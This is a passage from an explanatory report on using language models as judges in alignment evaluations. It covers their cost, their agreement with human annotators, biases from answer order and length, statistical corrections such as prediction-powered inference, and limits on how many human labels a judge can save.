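Fine-tuning adds the cost of training examples and of the training itself. In an early example, *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) collected questions, paired up answers from 11 language models, and had GPT-4 score each pair and give reasons. They spent about $4,000 on 100,000 training examples, or 4 cents each, and then fine-tuned open-weight models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters to reproduce the scores.

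A larger starting model needed less training data. The 33-billion-parameter model agreed with GPT-4 on 85.4% of cases after training on 3,500 examples, which would cost about $140 at the same rate. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 83.7% after training on all 100,000. However, the larger model costs more to run, because it took 15 minutes to judge 5,000 pairs on eight processors, compared with three minutes for the smaller one.

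A fine-tuned judge may also fail on material unlike its training examples. When Salinas and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM on Chatbot Arena votes, it agreed with people 42% of the time, no better than always choosing the longer answer. They attribute this to the prompts, which were longer and more complex than those in its training data.

Human training labels cost far more than GPT-4's did. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on 20,160 pairs of AI-built websites, using votes from people who had asked for the websites and tried them. In a later set of votes collected the same way, users spent an average of 230 seconds on the websites before voting. At that pace, paying crowd workers $16 an hour plus the platform fee to label the training set would cost about $27,000. The reward model predicted about 70%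 of people's choices correctly, compared with about 69% for the best prompted judge in the study. Few alignment teams could justify $27,000 for that gain alone, though a reward model is also cheaper to run.

### The price of a verdict

Providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. The cost of running a judge is:

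cost = N × v × (T_in × p_in + T_out × p_out) / 1,000,000

N is the number of items, and v is the number of votes, or separate verdicts, per item. T_in and T_out are the tokens read and written per vote, and p_in and p_out are the prices per million input and output tokens.

Suppose the instructions, the user's message and the reply come to 1,500 tokens, and the judge writes a 200-token verdict. Prices vary between providers, so the table assumes $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for a frontier model. For an open-weight model it uses Salinas and colleagues' estimate for Llama 3.1 70B on rented hardware, 35 cents per million tokens of either kind. (Their paper lists this as a price per thousand tokens, but it fits their other figures only as a price per million.)

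| Judge, for 5,000 items | Tokens read per vote | Tokens written per vote | One vote | Three votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, short verdict | 1,500 | 200 | $3 | $9 |
| Frontier, short verdict | 1,500 | 200 | $63 | $188 |
| Frontier, long reasoning first | 1,500 | 2,200 | $313 | $938 |
| Frontier, operating software for 30 steps | 525,000 | 3,000 | $13,500 | $40,500 |

Teams pay for repeated votes because a judge can give different scores to the same reply. When Kochelka and colleagues ran the same prompt twice on their 540 tuning examples, Kimi K3 changed 8.9% of its scores and DeepSeek's model changed 11.1%. Averaging v independent votes divides the variance of the score by v, so four votes halve the random error at four times the cost.

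Giving every reply the same number of votes wastes money when some replies are much harder to score than others. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, show that, to keep the largest error small, the number of votes should be proportional to the variance of a reply's scores:

n_i = B × σ_i² / Σ σ_j²

B is the total number of votes and σ_i² is the variance for reply i. Suppose 80 easy replies have a variance of 0.1 and 20 hard ones have a variance of 1.6. With 400 votes, the rule gives one vote to each easy reply and 16 to each hard one, so every score has a standard error of 0.32. Giving every reply four votes would leave the hard replies with a standard error of 0.63. Lowering that to 0.32 while keeping the votes equal would take 16 votes per reply, or 1,600 in total.

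A team does not know these variances in advance, so Saha and colleagues estimate them by collecting a few votes on every reply, then assign each further vote to the reply whose score is most uncertain. They report the same worst-case error with almost half as many votes as the closest practical alternatives. They assume that a judge's errors average out to zero. If a judge consistently scores flattering replies too highly, more votes make the estimate more precise but do not remove the bias.

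### Cheaper tokens and longer judgements

Judging at a given standard has become much cheaper. Zhu and colleagues paid 4 cents per example for GPT-4's scores in 2023. Salinas and colleagues put the cost of the Arena-Hard judge, which used a later version of GPT-4, at 5 cents per verdict, and the cost of their own medium-sized open-weight judge at 0.05 cents. The two judges' rankings of 20 chatbots matched the human ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.93, a difference well within the margin of error.

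The best available judge can still be expensive, as Kochelka and colleagues found with Claude Opus 5. At the prices assumed in the table, it would cost about $2,600 to get two short verdicts on each of their outputs, one on faithfulness and one on fluency. A team saves the most from falling prices if it keeps using a judge that is already good enough.

Long reasoning can cancel the saving. In the table, 2,000 tokens of reasoning make a verdict five times as expensive, and they may not make it much better. In Kochelka and colleagues' study, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high increased its reasoning from 66 to 140 tokens per verdict. Its kappa rose from 0.70 to 0.74 on the tuning labels but fell slightly on the held-out ones. The extra tokens would cost only about 0.2 cents per verdict at the assumed price, so the team could afford to test the higher setting but had little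 reason to pay for it on every output.

Judges cost far more when they act as agents, which can search the web, run code or operate the software they are assessing before giving a verdict. Chi and colleagues' agents looked at a screenshot, chose an action such as a click, and looked at the result, for up to 30 steps per website or game. The model usually rereads the earlier steps each time, so the number of tokens it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If it starts with 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, it reads 525,000 tokens in 30 steps. That comes to $2.70 per program. Three crowd labels for one chatbot reply cost a similar amount, $3.20, including their share of the set-up cost. Some providers discount text that the model has already read, and a 90% discount would cut the agent's cost to about 48 cents.

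For that money, the judge can detect faults that are hard to find by reading code. In Chi and colleagues' tests on games, it identified 71.1% of broken features, compared with 63.0% for an agent that only read the code. The gain was smaller for predicting which of two websites people would prefer. Gemini 3 Flash was right 65.6% of the time from code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot, and 69.1% with a full record of the agent's actions. GPT-5.6 Luna showed no significant gain.

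Cheaper forms of interaction kept part of the benefit. Random clicking, for example, needs no model calls to choose the actions. A reward model given only recordings of random clicks, with no source code, matched people's choices 68.0% of the time, compared with 70.1% for one given step-by-step interaction. Random clicking worked less well for games, where useful actions are harder to find by chance.

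You et al. compared agentic judges with ordinary reasoning judges on fixed pairs of text answers and found no consistent advantage. On JudgeBench, a set of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, the best agentic judge scored 66.7% and the best ordinary one 67.7%. These tests supply all the text in advance, so an agentic judge has little chance to benefit from looking further. A team studying sycophancy would rarely need an agentic judge, since the evidence of flattery is in the reply. A team checking whether a coding agent really deleted a file has to look at the file system. Such a team can still save money by using a short verdict for clear cases and an agentic judge for the rest, as You et al. recommend.

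### Checking a judge again when its model changes

A company that offers a model only as an online service can update it, raise its price or withdraw it. Zhu and colleagues warned in 2023 that such changes make results hard to reproduce. Even if a research team keeps its prompt the same, the updated model may apply it differently, so a rise in measured sycophancy could come from the judge even though the chatbot has not changed.

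In Kochelka and colleagues' results, the size of the effect depended on the judge. Kimi K3 scored outputs based on altered facts 0.05 points lower than those based on true facts. With DeepSeek's model, the gap on the same outputs was 0.18 points, large enough to support a different conclusion. Kimi K3's scores were also higher than the human labels, by 0.35 points when the facts were true and by 0.16 when they were altered. The 0.19-point difference between those errors is almost four times the gap Kimi K3 measured.

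A new check should therefore compare the judge with people separately for each group that the study contrasts. It also needs enough labels. With 108 labels and agreement of about 71%, the standard error is more than 4 percentage points, so the check would catch a collapse in agreement but could easily miss a five-point decline. If the old model is still available and the team kept the judged outputs as well as the scores, the team can run both models on those outputs and measure the shift directly at little cost.

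A team that keeps its own copy of an open-weight model avoids forced changes, but it also has to fix the prompt, temperature, software and numerical precision. An open-weight model hosted by someone else gives less protection, since the provider may choose the precision. Running a 70-billion-parameter model privately requires a large processor, but a team can rent one for the hour or so that 5,000 verdicts take. Renting an H100 all month at $2.79 an hour would cost about $2,000.

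Even if the judge stays the same, a team needs some new reference labels when it studies new chatbots, because the judge's agreement with people can fall. This happened when Klem and Peters reused Cheng and colleagues' judge on newer chatbots and different posts.

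## How do judges' verdicts compare with people's?

The best-known comparison of a judge model with people is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. Six models answered the questions, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes.

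On answers to the first questions, GPT-4 and a person picked the same winner 85% of the time, while two people did so 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties, which removes about a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With ties included, the rates were 66% and 63%, and random verdicts would have agreed 33% of the time.

Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the chatbots being compared, from about 70% for similar chatbots to nearly 100% for those furthest apart. On early votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people 64% of the time, counting ties. The best large judge in Salinas and colleagues' 2025 search reached only 49% on votes from the same website, perhaps partly because the chatbots had become harder to tell apart.

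When people disagreed with GPT-4's verdict, Zheng and colleagues showed them its reasoning. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of those changes would have corrected mistakes, but others may only reflect how persuasive the reasoning was.

The study reported four weaknesses in judges: their verdicts depended on the order of the answers, they favored long answers, they may have favored their own outputs, and they graded mathematics poorly. It mostly measured helpfulness and covered little about safety.

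### Agreement by kind of task

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on eight sets of paired answers with human labels. The table gives the judges' average accuracy against those labels on five of the sets. For comparison, "length alone" is the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses only the answers' lengths.

| Set of pairs | Judge, one order | Judge, both orders | Length alone |
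|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (general chat) | 62.6% | 69.7% | 62% |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors' own questions) | 56.6% | 61.6% | 59% |
| PKU-Safe (safety) | 56.4% | 60.8% | 51% |
| JudgeBench (one answer is objectively correct) | 51.6% | 54.5% | 52% |
| LLMBar (the worse answer looks better) | 48.3% | 45.6% | 80% |

On everyday chat, the average judge given both orders did only a little better than a length rule on Arena but clearly beat it on MT-Bench. On safety, it was right about three times in five, compared with half the time for random guessing. Small models pull these averages down. A 24-billion-parameter judge from Mistral reached 71.6% on a separate sample of the safety pairs.

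In an early study of expert fields, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of answers to 25 requests in their own field. The judge agreed with the dietitians only 68% of the time and with the psychologists only 64%.

Such figures mean little unless we know how often experts agree with one another. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 matched physicians slightly better than they matched each other, and the same was true of the judge model in *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a study of business advice. *EuroExec* recruited 47 professionals, who wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on. Six frontier models answered each question, and two experts graded each answer against a rubric and a checklist, then ranked all six. The grading took more than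 4,000 hours. The judge model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, then graded and ranked the same answers.

The study compares rankings by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.34 to 0.43 between two experts, depending on the grading method, and 0.47 to 0.51 between the judge and a single expert. If there were no ties, these values would mean that two experts order 67–72% of pairs the same way, and the judge and an expert 74–76%.

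The judge also ranked the six models in the same overall order as the experts, but its rubric scores were more spread out. The experts' averages ranged from 3.04 to 4.14 out of 5, and the judge's from 2.72 to 4.54. On the checklists, the judge scored every model lower than the experts did, by 1 to 11 percentage points.

Arnal and colleagues dismiss the judge's higher correlation as an artefact of its more variable scores. That explanation is doubtful because tau depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching them would not change it. A simpler explanation is that each expert has personal quirks and the judge is closer to the experts' average. The study tested only one judge, but its results suggest that a team could use a judge to rank models on such questions and should not trust it to determine whether a model meets a professional standard.

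The human labels used to check safety judgements may themselves be flawed. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) distinguishes reliability (getting the same result when a measurement is repeated) from validity (measuring the intended thing). It argues that agreement with people supports a judge's validity only if the human labels are valid, and it takes safety alignment as one of its three cases.

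Their clearest example comes from text summarisation. In the SummEval dataset, annotators rated the fluency of five summaries side by side on a scale of 1 to 5, using a definition that covered only the quality of individual sentences. Later studies compared judges against those ratings but gave the judges a different task, with other definitions of fluency, scales such as 1–3 or 1–100, and summaries shown one or two at a time.

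The same can happen with a word like "harmful". A judge might mark any refusal as safe, while annotators mark down a refusal that leaves someone in danger without help. Chehbouni and colleagues' position paper does not measure how often this happens. A team can reduce the risk by giving the judge the annotators' guidelines and scale.

### Order of presentation

Zheng and colleagues measured how the order of two answers affects a judge model's verdict. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that the answers would be about equally good, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46%, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. When the verdict changed, it usually favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard because even people could not always tell the answers apart.

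The usual fix is to run the judge on each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. Across Mukherjee and Sitaram's eight sets, averaging the two orders raised mean accuracy from 57.7% to 62.5%. If a team only needs an average over many pairs, it can instead randomise the order and run the judge once per pair.

On LLMBar, averaging the judges' verdicts over both answer orders lowered their accuracy. The judges tended to choose the longer answers, which are usually the worse ones in this set, and errors caused by answer order had partly masked this tendency.

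### Length

Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each one by repeating the list's items in other words. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 only 9%. LLMBar shows that newer judges can also be misled by how an answer looks. The 50 judges tested on it averaged 45.6% on its misleading pairs, although their median score on its easy pairs was 89%.

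*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite error, with judges giving longer answers less credit than people did. It tested six judges on 5,000 Chatbot Arena questions and on 2,780 answers that people had graded against rubrics, and every judge showed this bias in both datasets. On Arena, one standard deviation of extra length lowered a judge's log-odds of preferring the longer answer, relative to people's preferences, by between 0.54 (GPT-4.1) and 2.05 (GPT-4.1 nano). Those shifts would turn an even chance of preferring the longer answer into 37% and 11%, respectively.

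The two findings are compatible, because padding can mislead a judge that still favors length less than visitors to Chatbot Arena do. But they call for different fixes. If people's preferences are the standard, removing a judge's remaining preference for length would make it agree with them less. If the team thinks people are wrong to reward length, it has to correct the human labels too. Maia Polo and colleagues did not vary answer length experimentally, so some other feature of long answers may explain part of the gap.

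### The judge's own outputs and its imitators

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 favoured itself by 25%. Both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to say whether judges prefer their own outputs.

A judge may also favour models trained on its own outputs, or on those of a closely related model, because they copy its style. MT-Bench gives only indirect evidence of this. After LLaMA-7B was trained on about 3,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, the score GPT-4 gave it rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Most of the 3.2-point gain from GPT-4 may still reflect a real improvement, since chat training teaches a model to answer the question,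 and people also preferred the chat-trained models.

To avoid direct self-preference, researchers can choose a judge from a developer whose models are not being tested, as Arnal and colleagues did with DeepSeek. But models from different developers can still share errors.

### Better prompts

A reference solution helps a judge model a great deal on questions with a right answer. With Zheng and colleagues' ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a maths problem in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 6 when they told it to solve the problem before grading, though it often copied the mistake from the answer it was grading. It fell to 3 when they had GPT-4 solve the problem separately and then included its solution in the grading prompt.

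Adding examples of good verdicts has had mixed results. With three examples, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both answer orders 77.5% of the time, up from 65%, but each verdict cost four times as much. Maia Polo and colleagues found that examples worked poorly compared with correcting the verdicts afterwards.

### Corrections from a few human labels

A team can also leave the judge alone and learn from a small human sample how to translate its verdicts. For yes-or-no labels, the simplest version of Maia Polo and colleagues' method takes the judge's probability p that a reply is, say, sycophantic, and estimates the probability that a person would say so:

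P(person says yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × ln(p / (1 − p)))))

The human labels determine a and b. A b below 1 means that the judge is overconfident, and a negative a means that it returns yes too readily. Suppose a is −0.5 and b is 0.5. A reply that the judge rates at 95% then has a 73% chance of a human yes, and one that it rates at 60% has a 43% chance, so the verdict on the second reply changes to no. If the judge's provider does not reveal p, the team can estimate it by collecting many verdicts on the same reply. Maia Polo and colleagues collected 50 from each of their three open-weight judges. This would have cost too much with their three GPT judges, so they took p directly from those.

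The correction was fitted on samples of 20 to 320 human labels. On both datasets, the corrected verdicts were consistently more accurate than the raw ones and better calibrated: when the method gave a 70% chance, people agreed closer to 70% of the time. But two replies with the same p always get the same correction, so this version cannot find a flattering reply that the judge confidently missed. Adding features such as length can separate such cases, but most of the improvement came without them.

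With an open-weight judge, a team can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human label from the model's internal activations. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared repairs on six judges and four sets of pairs, allowing 256 human labels:

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's ordinary verdict | 56.8% |
| Both orders | 60.0% |
| Prompt telling the judge to ignore length and order | 61.7% |
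| Probe | 68.2% |

The probe's advantage came almost entirely from the two sets where length predicts the human label well, and was close to zero on JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena. On LLMBar, the probe still reached 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels, which suggests it learned more than a rule about length. A team can therefore check first how well length alone predicts its human labels. A probe is worth trying if length predicts about 75% or more of them correctly.

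Fine-tuning the whole judge on human labels can make it worse. When Mukherjee and Sitaram fine-tuned the Mistral judge on 3,349 labels, its score fell from 70.0% to 65.9% overall, and from 71.6% to 56.9% on safety. A probe trained on the same labels reached 75.3% overall. The fine-tuning used a standard training recipe without adjustment, so a more careful attempt might have done better.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

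*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test for whether a judge is good enough to replace annotators, which none of these numbers settles. The judge passes if it represents a group of annotators at least as well as a member of that group does. The test requires at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled.

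1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, compute the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the annotator left out.
2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the annotator's, and how often the annotator's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both. Call these two rates ρ_judge and ρ_human.
3. Test whether ρ_judge is greater than ρ_human − ε. The allowance ε reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
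4. Repeat for every annotator, and correct for having run several tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The test in step 3 is a one-sided paired t-test. Each item gets a value d of 1 if the annotator was closer to the others, −1 if the judge was, and 0 for a tie. With n items, a mean of d̄ and a standard deviation of s:

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

Suppose crowd workers Ann, Ben and Cara each label the same 100 chatbot replies as sycophantic or not, and ε is 0.1. With two possible labels, the judge is closer to Ben and Cara than Ann is only when she disagrees with everyone else, including the judge. Ann is closer to them only when all three people agree and the judge disagrees. The number of such replies, 8 in this invented example, is therefore the same for each annotator.

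| Left out | Judge closer | Annotator closer | Tied | ρ_judge | ρ_human | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 14 | 8 | 78 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.0005 |
| Ben | 9 | 8 | 83 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.005 |
| Cara | 4 | 8 | 88 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.043 |

For Ann, d̄ is (8 − 14) / 100 = −0.06 and s is 0.468, so t = (−0.06 − 0.1) / 0.0468 = −3.4, which gives the p-value in the table.

Each test could produce a false win, and the tests are related because they reuse the same labels. Calderon and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins. For three tests and a limit of 5%, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. Cara's p-value of 0.043 would have counted as a win on its own, but it is above even the largest of these thresholds. The judge still wins against the other two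 annotators, so it passes.

At the earlier rate of $2 for three crowd labels, labeling the 100 replies would cost $200, not counting set-up. If three doctors labeled them instead, at five minutes per label, it would cost about $5,000, including the platform's fee.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At least one model passed with some prompt on every dataset except MT-Bench. On 77% of MT-Bench items, GPT-4o was at least as close to the other experts as a randomly chosen expert was, but it did not win against any of the three experts. The dataset had only 120 items, with about two experts per item, which makes a win hard to prove.

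Results could also differ between criteria within one dataset. When experts assessed chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers on ten criteria, every model passed on sensitivity and failed on the same four others, which often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. A team that wants labels for both flattery and honesty should therefore test the judge on each.

### What a pass leaves open

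The test takes the human group as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the best possible judge always gives the annotators' majority label. A judge that repeated every mistake of the majority would get a perfect score, while one that caught factual errors the annotators had missed would score worse than they did. A judge can also pass because the annotators' labels are poor, so the team should report how well the annotators agree and use experts where it can. If it can afford only one expert, it can test whether the judge matches that expert better than cheaper annotators do.

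Whether a judge passes also depends heavily on the allowance, ε. Without it, the judge in the example would not have beaten anyone, not even Ann. In Calderon and colleagues' simulations, a judge exactly as noisy as the annotators passed with an ε of 0.2 on fewer than 50 items, but failed with an ε below 0.1. They suggest the largest ε when the annotators are experts, because experts cost the most, but experts often label the cases in which mistakes do the most harm. A team that labels dangerous medical advice may have good reason to set ε near zero, even if a judge would save it a lot of money.

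When some labels are rare, a judge can also score well by nearly always giving the common one. In SummEval, annotators gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency with the source. The only model that did particularly well on that criterion was a small Mistral model that also gave the top score most of the time. Its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. If sycophancy is rare, a judge that never flags it could pass in the same way. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels.

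Even with good annotators and balanced labels, we can learn little from a pass about which mistakes the judge makes. In the example, the judge contradicted all three people on 8 replies. If those replies all came from the same chatbot, the judge could pass and still rank that chatbot wrongly.

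## How many human labels can a judge save when measuring a model?

A judge can usually save at most half of the human labels that a team needs to measure one of the best models, and often far fewer. The team still needs some human labels because a judge that is right most of the time may rank models incorrectly.

### How an accurate judge can reverse a ranking

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) demonstrates this on the multiple-choice test MMLU. The researchers scored each model by how often its answers matched a judge model's answers, instead of using the answer key. One judge was GPT-4, which answers 84% of MMLU correctly. It scored Claude Sonnet and several invented models, which the researchers made better than Claude Sonnet by known amounts by correcting some of its mistakes. GPT-4's scores put these models badly out of order. Scores from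 Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate, also put the ten best models from a public leaderboard badly out of order.

A judge can even reverse the true order of the models. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Whenever a model is right and the judge is wrong, the judge marks the model's answer wrong. The judge therefore gives model A 95% when its true score is 85%, and model B 85% when its true score is 95%. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens on yes-or-no questions whenever every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does. Real models come fairly close to that pattern, since a better model tends to get right most of what a worse one does.

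A judge that agrees closely with the reference labels can still rank models in the wrong order. If it agrees 85% of the time, it can overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, which in the worst case reverses two models almost 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so without further assumptions, a judge would need more than 99% agreement on each model to guarantee the right order.

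### Prediction-powered inference

A team can correct a judge's average without knowing why the judge makes mistakes. In prediction-powered inference, the judge scores every output, people label a small random sample, and the team subtracts the judge's average error on that sample. If h is the human score for an output and j is the judge's score, the estimate is:

θ̂ = (1/N) × Σ j + (1/n) × Σ (h − j)

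The first sum covers the N outputs that only the judge scored, and the second covers the n outputs that people also labelled. On average the estimate equals the true human score, however biased the judge is. Its variance is:

Var(θ̂) = Var(j) / N + Var(j − h) / n

More verdicts shrink the first term, but only more human labels or a better judge can shrink the second.

The invented judge from earlier flags 900 of 5,000 chatbot replies as flattering, including all 500 that really are. The team labels 500 randomly chosen replies and finds 54 flattering (10.8%), while the judge flagged 95 of the same replies (19.0%). The judge flagged 805 of the other 4,500 (17.9%). The corrected estimate is 17.9 + (10.8 − 19.0) = 9.7%, close to the true 10%.

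This removes the bias, but in this case it adds no precision. The standard error is 1.34 percentage points, the same as the 500 human labels would give without the judge. The judge's false alarms vary so much from sample to sample that they cancel the benefit of the extra verdicts.

The remedy is to give the judge less weight:

θ̂ = (average h on n) + λ × (average j on N − average j on n)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original estimate, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best weight is λ = Cov(h, j) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(j)), which is 0.5 here. The judge flagged a slightly larger share of the labelled sample than of the remaining replies, so the sample probably contained more flattery than usual. The tuned method therefore lowers the human figure from 10.8% to 10.2%. It also reduces the standard error to 0.99 percentage points. Matching that with human labels alone would take about 918 of them.

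### The sample efficiency factor

With unlimited judge scores, the gain from the tuned method depends only on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones:

sample efficiency factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.6 the factor is 1 / 0.64 = 1.56, so 640 human labels do the work of 1,000.

| Correlation ρ | Sample efficiency factor | Human labels that do the work of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
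| 0.3 | 1.10 | 910 |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 640 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 510 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 360 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 190 |

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no scores and a random sample of human labels, no other unbiased method can do better unless it also models how the scores depend on the prompt.

Agreement is a poor guide to this factor. The next table applies the formula to the three invented judges of flattery.

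| Judge | Agreement | Judge bias | Correlation | Sample efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 90% | −10 points | None | 1.00 |
| Flags 500 replies, half of them wrongly | 90% | 0 | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| Flags 900 replies, including all 500 that flatter | 92% | +8 points | 0.71 | 2.03 |

Of the two judges that flag anything, the more biased one saves more labels. Its bias does no harm once the team has measured it, and its flags are more informative about which replies flatter. A judge with no bias can still save no labels, and Dorner and colleagues show that this is possible at any level of agreement from 50% to just under 100%.

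### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the labels

The main theorem of Dorner and colleagues concerns models that are at least as good as their judge. It assumes that human and judge scores are both yes-or-no, that people label a random sample, and that the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the model succeeds at its task. Under these conditions, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the sample efficiency factor is at most 2, however many judge verdicts the team collects.

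Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. A judge that is no more accurate than the model makes at least 100 mistakes. In the best case, it rejects all 100 wrong answers and makes its 100 mistakes by rejecting correct ones. Even then, half of its 200 rejections are mistaken, and people still need human labels to estimate that share. This judge would reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of 1.8, and the factor approaches 2 as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

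In alignment research, the rarer the misbehaviour, the more accurate a judge has to be to save more than half the labels. A chatbot that flatters in 2% of its replies has a 98% success rate at avoiding flattery, so a judge that agrees with people on 97% of the replies cannot save more than half the labels, even if it is the more capable model in other respects. Cheng and colleagues' judge reached 88% agreement on one form of sycophancy. At that level, this limit would apply to any chatbot that avoids the fault in at least 88% of its replies.

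Dorner and colleagues often found smaller savings in their experiments than the limit allows. They calculated the best possible factor for various judges and models on MMLU, and it stayed below 2 except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and expert votes as the reference, the factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. These results cover models from 2024 or earlier, and both judges and the models they assess have improved since then.

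The researchers also tried using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to a model's answer, instead of a right-or-wrong verdict, to account for the judge's uncertainty. This raised the factor every time, but the factor stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker. It slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge.

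Larger savings are possible when the judge makes far fewer mistakes than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε, so a judge with a quarter of the model's error rate could in principle reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to 8. This can happen when a strong judge assesses a cheap, weak model, when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when a team has enough data to train a specialised judge. The same limits apply if the cheap labels come from crowd workers and the reference labels from experts.

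### Correcting a judge by its error rates

Another correction uses the judge's two error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends this formula:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-positive rate)

The earlier judge, which misses 10% of flattering replies and wrongly flags 30% of the others, flagged 36% of replies from a chatbot that flatters in 10% of its replies. The correction recovers the true rate, (0.36 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.30) = 10%.

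The team needs human labels to estimate the judge's two error rates, and it could use those labels to measure the chatbot directly instead. The paper calculates when adding the judge gives a better estimate than the human labels alone. If the judge's verdicts are unlimited and it is equally accurate on replies that flatter and replies that don't, it must be right at least 85.4% of the time, even in the most favorable case, where the chatbot flatters in exactly half its replies. A judge with 90% accuracy helps only if the true share of flattering replies is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges that the researchers tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

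These results are partly due to the choice of correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the error-rate formula has a higher variance than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. The formula divides by a number below 1, which magnifies every error in the estimated rates. If a chatbot flatters in 10% of its replies and the judge correctly classifies 90% of both flattering and non-flattering replies, the error-rate formula needs about 1,560 human labels to be as precise as 1,000 human labels without the judge, while the tuned version of prediction-powered inference needs about 610.

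A judge that is too weak for the error-rate formula can therefore still help, though sometimes only a little. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 judge comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models on Chatbot Arena, with human votes for a tenth of the data. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76–96 percentage points wide with the error-rate formula and 27–30 points wide with the tuned method. But each comparison had only 41 to 49 human votes, and a standard 90% interval from that many votes would be at most 26 points wide without a judge. The judges' estimated error rates also suggest that they would help only a little. If each model won half the time, the sample efficiency factors would range from about 1.02 to 1.28.

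The error-rate formula is more useful than prediction-powered inference when the human labels come from an older dataset. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the ones the team wants to measure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that this method becomes biased if, for example, 25% of the old replies were good and 50% of the new ones are. The error-rate formula stays accurate if the judge's error rate on good replies and its error rate on bad replies are each the same in both sets.

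Reusing human labels across several evaluations saves money but assumes that the judge's errors stay the same. That is a demanding assumption because the errors can vary from one chatbot to the next, so Dorner and colleagues advise estimating the bias anew for each model. A team that can afford fresh labels should draw them at random from the outputs of every model it compares and use the tuned method.

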